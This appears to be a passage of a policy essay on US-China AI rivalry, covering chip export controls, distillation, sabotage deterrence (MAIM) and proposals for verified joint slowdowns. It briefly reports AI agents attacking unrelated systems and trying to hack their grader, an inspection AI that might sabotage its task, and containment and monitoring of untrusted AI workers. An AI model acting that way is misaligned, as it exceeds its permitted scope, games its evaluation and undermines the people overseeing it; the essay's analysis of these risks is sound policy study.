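Until November 2026, the controls depended largely on who owned the chips. A Chinese company needed a licence to put advanced chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, and would probably not get one. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to Chinese customers over the internet.

The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. That equals about 760 H200s, at 15,832 each, or less than 1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid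 the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Operators that already served such customers when the rule took effect on 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule on Chinese customers does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. That exemption will be hard to police, because the chips that run these systems can also train language models.

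The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) that the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures and accused the United States of departing from what the two presidents had agreed.

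### What slowed China and what it learned to replace

The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies is the chips they try to buy. They asked for more than 400,000 H200s, a chip two years old and a generation behind, even though Huawei was selling its own chips in China. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem, and that money never had been.

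Smuggling has covered part of the shortage. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all as powerful as an H100, they would amount to more than one and a half Horingers. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Some of those chips may have gone to China, according to Johnson, but nobody has shown how many.

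Some of China's apparent substitution of domestic chips for foreign ones also involved evading export controls. CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of the main silicon dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and that Huawei had obtained them through front companies. Huawei's sales therefore overstate what Chinese factories could make at the time.

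Controls on finished chips encourage China to replace American chips with its own, while controls on chipmaking equipment and memory make that harder. When the United States stops Nvidia from selling to China, Chinese companies have to buy from Huawei, which gains customers, money and engineers willing to write software for its chips. But when the United States also withholds lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, Huawei struggles to make enough chips for those customers. This helps explain why Huawei can have a protected market and still produce much less compute than Nvidia.

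Huawei's chips are nevertheless becoming more useful. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reported in December 2026 that the Ascend 950 was handling a substantial share of the live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Answering users is easier to move to new chips than training, because a company can spread the questions over many small groups of chips, while a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly without failing. DeepSeek's switch shows that China can free Nvidia chips for training by using Huawei's to answer users, even if Huawei's chips never train a frontier model.

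Chip scarcity also rewarded efficiency. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours. Meta had used about 31 million H100 GPU-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. V3 was larger, but it used only about a twentieth of its parameters on each piece of text, and DeepSeek's engineers rewrote low-level software to get around the H800's slow connections. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the experiments before the final run, so it doesn't measure the total computing time needed to develop the model.

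An efficiency gain helps the follower catch up only until the leader has it too. DeepSeek published its methods, so American laboratories could use them on many more chips. If the United States and China both learn to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, a seven-to-one American advantage in compute doesn't change.

It is hard to say how large the United States' lead would be without the controls. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and would have sought self-reliance anyway. After four years of controls, Chinese developers remain close behind American ones. The evidence that the controls slowed China's growth in compute is much stronger than the evidence that they slowed its progress on models. The H200 episode also suggests that Washington can't reverse China's shift to domestic chips by resuming sales, since Beijing now protects Huawei's market itself.

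### Distillation

A follower can also learn from the leader's finished models. In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects its answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The answers can include worked solutions, which give the weaker model examples of how to approach a problem. The follower still needs a capable model to start from, and that model tends to improve most on the kinds of questions the follower asked. But the follower avoids much of the work of discovering what good answers look like. Distillation is one form of *spillover*, the flow of knowledge from leader to follower, and it shortens the follower's catch-up time.

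On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Developers everywhere distil models, usually their own, and the practice is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict it when the aim is to build a competitor.

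In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a November Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. It is a standard technique, but that doesn't answer the complaint about using a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use. Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation has helped narrow the gap. An American official said Washington considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

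If the American official is right, chip controls are the wrong way to keep China's models behind. An American laboratory that sells access to its best model would be helping its rivals train theirs, and the only sure way to stop that would be to keep the model private. The controls would still limit how many copies of a distilled model China could run.

### China's own controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* explains that the controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to letting foreigners use them through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said that most AI technology would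 stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The draft would have little effect on American laboratories, which don't depend on Chinese models, but it could matter more to countries that use those models. It would also give Beijing the legal authority to stop its own companies from releasing a dangerous model, a power that any agreement would require.

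China has more leverage through its supply of rare earths. On 9 October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a licence to export many products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in South Korea. China suspended the new rules for a year, and in return the United States suspended a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones.

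### Time for an agreement, or a reason to refuse one

Supporters can argue that the controls make an agreement more likely. The controls keep China's compute small, so a Chinese breakout would be slower and the United States would have more time to respond. They also give the United States something to offer. The November rule makes data centres investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers, and inspectors would want the same information.

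Critics see the United States as demanding restraint from a rival it is trying to hold back. As in the pause game, a joint pause would leave China in second place. Export controls that will continue whatever China does worsen that position without giving China any reason to pause. They may also reduce what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. TSMC makes the H200 there, and without access to Taiwan's best chips, China would lose less if fighting shut the factories.

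The case for export controls as a way to prepare for verification weakens as China replaces American chips with its own. When a Chinese company buys an Nvidia chip through a licensed sale, American officials know that the chip exists and roughly where it went. They have no such record of a Huawei chip. A China that depended entirely on its own factories might have less compute, but outsiders would find that compute harder to count.

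The controls' effect on trust is less clear than either government suggests. China complained that the November rule violated the presidents' understanding, and Stanciuc (2026) noted in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that the threat of retaliation came days before a summit. Trump and Xi still discussed AI in Shenzhen. So a new control doesn't necessarily end the talks, though it may make each side's promises less credible when they negotiate specifics.

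The critics are right about incentives as the policy stands. The United States has explained what it fears from Chinese AI, but it hasn't said what China could do to have the controls lifted. Without conditions for lifting them, the controls can only delay China. Supporters who want to use the controls as bargaining power would have to be willing to sell China something they would prefer it not to have.

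### Could chips be the payment?

The exchange of October 2025 shows that the two governments can trade one control for another. An agreement to limit frontier AI would be harder to trade for, because what China received in return could help it break the agreement. Suppose the United States has seven units of compute and China has one. If the United States lets China have a second unit in return for the agreement, the American advantage falls from 7:1 to 3.5:1. By Parrack's square-root estimate, American research would then be about 1.9 times as fast as China's, down from 2.6 times, so the United States would have less time to respond if China broke the agreement.

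The choice of payment therefore matters a great deal.

| Possible payment | What the United States could take back | Effect on China's own chip industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented computing in other countries | All of it, within hours | Takes some customers from Huawei |
| Finished chips | Future shipments only | Takes more customers from Huawei |
| High-bandwidth memory | Future shipments only | Lets Huawei make more chips |
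| Chipmaking machines | Spare parts and servicing | Raises Chinese output for years |

Rented computing would be the safest thing for the United States to offer. It could monitor how much China used and cut off access after a breach, which would immediately restore the 7:1 ratio. Under the November rule, the bureau reviews licence applications case by case, so it could approve more of them while China complied.

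China has the opposite ranking. It wants machines and memory because they would end its dependence, and it has just left H200s in Hong Kong, which shows how little it values finished chips that Washington can stop selling. It also has good reason to doubt American promises. The United States banned the H20 and then allowed it, and it restricted rented chips ten months after opening the way to H200 sales. If the United States offered more chips in return for a slowdown, Chinese officials would have to ask whether the offer would last.

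Small, repeated exchanges would reduce the problem on both sides. China could rent more computing power after each successful inspection, and neither government would lose much from a single broken promise. This would work for civilian uses, where Chinese companies want more compute than they have. It would be a poor way to secure restraint on superintelligence if Beijing believed that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, because no amount of rented computing power would make up for coming second.

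## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A threat might restrain a government that no payment could satisfy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would not try to monopolise superintelligence if it expected its rivals to disable the project first. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

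### From spying to open attack

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing because a follower would be likely to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the threat of such an attack to be known, so that the leader holds back and nobody has to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, fully automated AI research that could set off an intelligence explosion. They argue that it would endanger rivals whether the state that started it kept control of the result or lost it. In Tan's model of the race, a state that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. Sabotage would give that state a third choice besides racing and waiting.

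Rivals would escalate in steps. They would begin by spying on the project, which they do anyway. If it looked dangerous, they could covertly disrupt its training runs, then attack it openly with cyberweapons, and strike its data centres only as a last resort. Attacking targets unrelated to AI would be an even more serious step. Each step warns the leader and gives it a chance to stop the project before the next.

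Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that states are already close to this situation, but that keeping it stable requires care. They want governments to explain their escalation ladders to each other, build data centres far from cities, open them to inspection, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But in each case the saboteur was either at war with its target or much stronger. Under MAIM, China would have to make a believable threat against the United States in peacetime while it is the follower.

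### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM relies on the threat of a first strike, which MAD discourages. The RAND political scientist Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and hope it will hold for some years, until states can build something more reliable. They therefore object when critics test it against the requirements of MAD. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is the most detailed such test. Much of it still applies despite the objection, because a threat to strike first also needs a visible target and a reason to strike.

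| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility | A state can usually see missiles coming | Outsiders can see data centres, but much less of the software |
| Red line | A nuclear strike is unmistakable | AI takes over research gradually |
| Vulnerability | Cities are exposed, but enough weapons survive to retaliate | The leader's AI project has to stay exposed |
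| Attribution | The victim usually knows who attacked | A saboteur may stay hidden |
| Escalation | Fear of retaliation discourages the first attack | Enforcing the threat may mean making the first attack |

Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply concerns attribution. The risk of sabotage may deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible, and anonymity protects the saboteur from retaliation. Still, a leader that blames a failed training run on a software bug learns nothing about its rival's red lines. It could also blame the wrong rival. Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has less hope of competing, and the United States might mistake a Russian attack for a Chinese one.

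Escalation is harder to control. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China believed that, even the early steps of escalation would look dangerous. MAIM also requires both governments to think advanced AI is worth fighting over. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that the leader will slow down only if it already believes that its rival sees the danger and will act. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts do not currently expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage.

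### Seeing a bid for superintelligence in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are unreliable indicators of progress, because a new algorithm can matter just as much. American policymakers said they were surprised when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A state that monitored only chips and data centres could miss an important algorithmic breakthrough, or mistake a national cloud-computing project for an attempt to build superintelligence.

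Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids were rare. Suppose one suspicious project in 20 is a real bid and an intelligence agency judges projects correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 suspicious projects, it would catch 45 of the 50 real bids and miss five. It would also raise the alarm over 95 of the 950 harmless projects, so about two alarms in three would be false. That error rate is tolerable if an alarm leads to more spying, but it makes an alarm a terrible basis for a missile strike. The ladder helps if there is time to climb it slowly.

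Arnold thinks there may not be time. Critics have suggested that a recursion might take only days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. They also argue that inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines, which would leave more margin for error.

In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis points out that this plan is circular. States are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage. But if they need inspections to tell whether a rival has crossed the line, they can't make the threat precise enough to get them. They could instead threaten something easier to find, such as AI projects that aren't dangerous or targets unrelated to AI, but that would look much more like blackmail.

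The line that would trigger an attack is also vague. AI systems will speed up AI researchers' work a little more each year, so a leader can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how devastating the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

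That example is less helpful than it looks because everyone would notice if the grid went down, even though nobody knows exactly where the American threshold is. A laboratory could hand over the last parts of its research to AI without any visible sign. A state can deter a rival while staying vague about how it will respond, but it has a much bigger problem if it can't tell whether anything has happened.

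Abecassis would move the line back to things outsiders can count, such as advanced chip production or the amount of compute in one place. States would then have more time to respond, but they would also have to give up many harmless and useful kinds of AI.

### Would sabotage stop the project?

Strategists distinguish between deterrence by *denial*, which convinces a state that its plan will fail, and deterrence by *punishment*, which threatens to make it suffer even if the plan succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial, but Abecassis doubts that it would do enough to make a project fail. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often covertly sabotage each other's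 AI projects, and both continue more slowly.

If sabotage only delays a project, a determined state may accept the delay. The threat would then have to include punishment, such as attacks on unrelated targets, and that raises the risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the projects are more fragile than this. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily move them underground. The supply chain for the best chips is also easy to disrupt. Mazarr answers that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

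They are partly talking about different tasks. A rival might need to disable only a few sites to interrupt the largest training run, but it would have to disable many more to keep the leader from starting again elsewhere. Frontier projects could therefore be easy to interrupt but hard to stop permanently, which fits what Abecassis saw in the war games.

Some facilities may also be harder to disable than they look. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American authorities could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Foreign sabotage is a different problem, but these events are a reason not to assume that anyone can simply switch a data centre off.

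Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr at RAND also object that a state which stops its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses the same thing it would lose if its rival sabotaged it, so it might as well keep going and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push a state towards safer methods and make it spend money on defences. This works if the red line is narrow, because a state that gives up only autonomous AI research keeps the rest of its AI industry and so has something to lose by going further. But a narrow line is the hardest for rivals to monitor, and the broader line that Abecassis prefers leaves less for a compliant state to keep.

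### What the capability gap does to the threat

A follower has little reason to attack if it expects to stay close behind. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the size of the gap matters, not which country reaches superintelligence a week earlier. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counted stealing a rival's model as a kind of sabotage because theft narrows the gap. But a follower with far less compute may fall behind even with the same model.

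The gap between the two powers and the leader's defences together affect whether the follower attacks. Suppose, for example, that the follower would lose 100 if the leader dominated it and 200 in a major war. Sabotage carries a 20% chance of war, so the expected loss from war is 40. The follower attacks if sabotage would reduce its expected loss from domination by more than 40.

| Situation | Chance that the leader would dominate | Chance that sabotage works | Expected loss prevented | Follower's choice |
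| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The gap will stay small | 30% | 60% | 18 | Hold back |
| The gap will grow, and the project is exposed | 80% | 60% | 48 | Attack |
| The gap will grow, and the project is well defended | 80% | 30% | 24 | Hold back |

In the last row, the leader is safe from attack, and the follower can no longer do much about its 80% chance of being dominated. A follower that sees the leader starting to fortify its data centres therefore has a reason to attack before the leader finishes. This is Powell's commitment problem again, with the follower as the declining state.

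The leader could also threaten to retaliate. In the middle row, raising the chance of war from 20% to above 24% would stop the attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe this as an alternative for the United States, which would harden its projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

The leader has more to lose but also has better means of defence. The United States has so much more compute that sabotage could do far more damage to American AI than to Chinese AI. But if each country destroyed half of the other's compute, a seven-to-one American advantage would not change.

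Delaney later estimated how likely MAIM is with the United States as leader and China as follower. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gave a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The result falls to 15% if each estimate is ten percentage points lower and rises to 39% if each is ten points higher. It assumes that China attacks, so it doesn't measure the chance that threats alone would keep the peace.

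Hendrycks and Khoja respond to fears of an early strike by arguing that the danger comes from the race itself and that MAIM's rules would reduce it. They are right that a frightened follower could attack without a doctrine. But a doctrine that normalizes sabotage would make it politically easier and encourage both countries to prepare attacks.

### A way to buy time, or a way to enforce an agreement

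Some of MAIM's critics would rather make both countries less vulnerable. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one state gains complete dominance. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while protecting and dispersing their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend a more resilient AI industry and better defences against an enemy's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

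Resilience is sensible if Mazarr is right that change will be gradual. If he is wrong, resilience leaves a follower with no way to stop a leader that is pulling away, and hardened American data centres would make that follower more afraid.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence and cooperation can both make a rival less likely to race, but they have more confidence in cooperation. They warn that deterrence would probably be temporary. Threats against large data centres don't stop researchers from improving algorithms and chips, so developers will eventually need fewer large sites to go beyond today's frontier. Stronger cybersecurity could also rule out milder forms of sabotage, leaving missiles as the only credible threat.

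The time gained could still be valuable for safety research. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a danger that states that deter each other would train their AI systems to outmanoeuvre powerful enemies, which would make the systems more inclined to seek power. They can't say whether deterrence would reduce the risk overall, or whether it would be more likely than a race to end in nuclear war. They think deterrence most deserves consideration when there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close.

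On this evidence, MAIM is a poor substitute for an agreement. Without one, the two governments would have to guess where the red lines are and whether a rival has crossed them, with the follower under the greater pressure. An agreement could set a limit both can measure and give inspectors a chance to settle doubts before either side acts. Delaney likewise thinks a lasting MAIM regime would depend on verification, because each side would otherwise be tempted to break out first.

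MAIM is more convincing as a backstop for agreements. Hendrycks and Khoja call its tools "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements, and argue that wary rivals won't accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations. This addresses a weakness of promises between unequal powers, because the follower might accept a limit more readily if it knew it could still disable the leader's project after a breach. Mazarr's promise not to attack could be part of the same agreement if it protected permitted work and lapsed when a state broke the limits.

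An open threat of sabotage worsens the trade-off Coe and Vaynman found in inspections, because each country would be showing inspectors the sites its rival has threatened to attack.

Sabotage is also too drastic a response to most violations. Neither government could credibly threaten to attack a data centre for exceeding a compute limit by 5%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention economic sanctions as a starting point, though they find few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to stop a state that expects to win a decisive advantage.

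## Proposals for a verified joint slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Plan A, from the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, and a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go much further. Both would have the United States and China inspect each other's chips and limit AI development together.

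### The call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up research on their own successors and could soon advance faster than people's ability to control them. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the grader evaluating it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

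Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators at once. Amodei did not want companies to stop training models, but he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if they spent it on *alignment*, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend.

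Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning. That company would keep its lead if every company slowed by the same amount.

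In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They called on Washington to back joint work with other countries on tools for controlling how fast automated AI development proceeds. Governments could then decide whether to use those tools to slow development.

### What happens if one country slows alone

The usual objection is that a country that slows down alone hands its lead to its rival. In the MIRI draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They expect that even if both countries paused, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years unless someone stopped it.

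In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Chinese companies could then take longer to catch up than their current lag. Suppose they are eight months behind and would progress at half their present speed without new American models to learn from. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones would need 16 months to catch up. This argument depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American models, which is disputed. Even if they rely on them heavily, the pause would delay the loss of the American lead but not prevent it.

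In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. His plan would therefore slow the United States while trying to preserve its lead, and would require China to cooperate while remaining behind.

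### Plan A: a tie by agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is mainly a recommendation, called Plan A, written as a story about the years to 2040. Its six authors chose a scenario because they think most policy proposals fail when someone tries to describe, year by year, how they would succeed. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who wrote a little of the text, explains that the scenario assumes the United States makes only good decisions and everyone else acts in their own interests, which includes cheating when it benefits them.

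In the story, a series of alarming AI advances in the late 2020s convinces the American president that the situation is out of control. Analysts warn that if the United States slows down alone, China will gain a dangerous advantage, so the president proposes a joint system of regulation, and the two countries agree on it in 2029. Without the agreement, somebody would have built superintelligence in 2030.

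The two governments begin with chips. All the companies that design or make advanced AI chips are in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two. The governments order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides watch the factories. They also search for the chips already in use. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a search could find 98.5% of existing chips.

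The owners then move the chips to licensed data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites". Auditors from the other country check that monitoring equipment there works and that nobody has tampered with it. According to Alexander, engineers could have this equipment ready in one to two years.

From the early 2030s, companies in both countries train stronger models under a common ceiling on capability. The two governments raise the ceiling together and by the same amount. Companies must publish all their AI research, which lets dozens of them around the world catch up with the frontier. Other countries join as observers with little say, and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

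In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities, when the best systems are about as capable as the most brilliant people. Billions of copies then work on alignment, medicine and almost everything else. They may not be trustworthy, so they work under guard. The data centres' connections to the outside are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards search everyone for storage devices on the way out, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. These precautions would not contain a superintelligence, so the governments don't allow one until about 2040, when they expect to have solved alignment.

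The planners also had to deal with unequal growth. If AI let the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, two economies that started equal would differ by a factor of (2.5/2)¹⁰, or about nine, after ten years. Alexander notes that the United States could then easily crush its rival. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor. Few governments have accepted foreign supervision of their economic growth, and this may be the least plausible part of the plan.

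The United States would give up its lead in models and the secrecy of its research. China would give up its chance of overtaking the United States, and could no longer hide how much compute it has or where it is. Each would let the other's inspectors into the buildings it most wants to protect.

The plan would deter breaches by keeping each side able to destroy the other's compute, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". This is close to MAIM, but with agreed limits and resident auditors.

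### The MIRI draft: a halt

MIRI's November 2025 draft provides for a much longer wait, perhaps decades. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that developers are not on course to find out in time. They say many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that no government would accept that risk from any other technology.

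The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. They would try to bring in every other country by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions. The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations).

| Total computation used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
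| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The draft sets a low upper limit on training computation. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms keep increasing what developers can achieve with the same amount of computation.

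Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so by a rough calculation, 16 of them would pass the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. The Colossus 2 data centre could reach the upper threshold in about 15 minutes if all its chips could work on a single run. Monthly inspections could miss a run that short, so the monitoring has to be continuous.

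The coalition would also ban research that would make the agreement harder to verify and research that leads towards superintelligence, since better algorithms could otherwise undo the limits on computation. It could answer violations with sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt a forbidden project if necessary.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft agreement gives up useful AI capabilities, hurts industry and financial markets, might expose secrets during inspections, and "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They also say the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet, and propose building up to it in stages.

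### Two ways of dealing with a lead

| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI progress during the agreement | Continues under a rising ceiling, then pauses | Stops |
| Intended length | Until about 2040 | Possibly decades |
| Frontier research | Public | Banned |
| Strongest AI allowed | Equal to the most brilliant people | Roughly today's |
| American lead in models | Disappears as others catch up | Remains, but nobody can build on it |
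| Answer to a breach | Threat to destroy compute | Sanctions, and disruption if needed |

Plan A closes the gap by helping the follower catch up, whereas the MIRI draft would leave much of it in place, at least at first. People could keep using existing AI, so American companies could keep running models that Chinese companies would no longer be allowed to match by training bigger ones. The United States would lose the future gains it expected from its lead, and China would avoid the risk of falling further behind. That is a better offer for China than a compute ratio, but it has the same flaw as the missile freeze proposed in 1964, which would have preserved each side's existing position.

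Plan A also would not make the two countries equal in everything, because the United States could still use its larger supply of compute to run more AI workers. Full equality would require the governments to agree on how to divide new chips as well as how high to set the ceiling.

Under a halt, a secret project using hidden chips only has to keep going to pull ahead, because the permitted frontier stops advancing. Under Plan A, it has to advance faster than dozens of companies with far more compute. But it also starts from a much better position, because everyone's research is public and the permitted models are extremely capable.

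### Checking chips and data centres

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Most proposals for providing these for large data centres are fairly concrete.

Under the MIRI draft, intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, measurements of electricity use, tips from insiders and inspections at short notice. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them.

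Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing, above all whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) mentions software that could classify a job from signs such as the chips' power draw and memory use. At first the coalition would station inspectors at the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips might do more of the monitoring and allow a wider range of uses.

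Such automation might ease the problem Coe and Vaynman found in older agreements, where inspectors learned too much. An AI system could read a laboratory's code and report only whether it contains a forbidden training method, much like the scanner at the Soviet missile factory. But both sides would have to trust the AI system, and Scher warns that someone might trick it or that it might itself try to sabotage the inspection.

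Much of this equipment is not ready. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists chip monitoring among the methods that still need substantial development. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on human inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres switch back on, so signatories would give up much less.

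### Research that needs few chips

Satellites can see the buildings that large training runs need, but many of the ideas that make training more efficient can be developed with very little computing power. Scher cites an analysis of the new algorithms behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, which found that developers could have worked out around half of them with fewer than eight H100 equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep twice that many chips without monitoring, and would require approval only at ten times that much computation. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small anywhere in the world.

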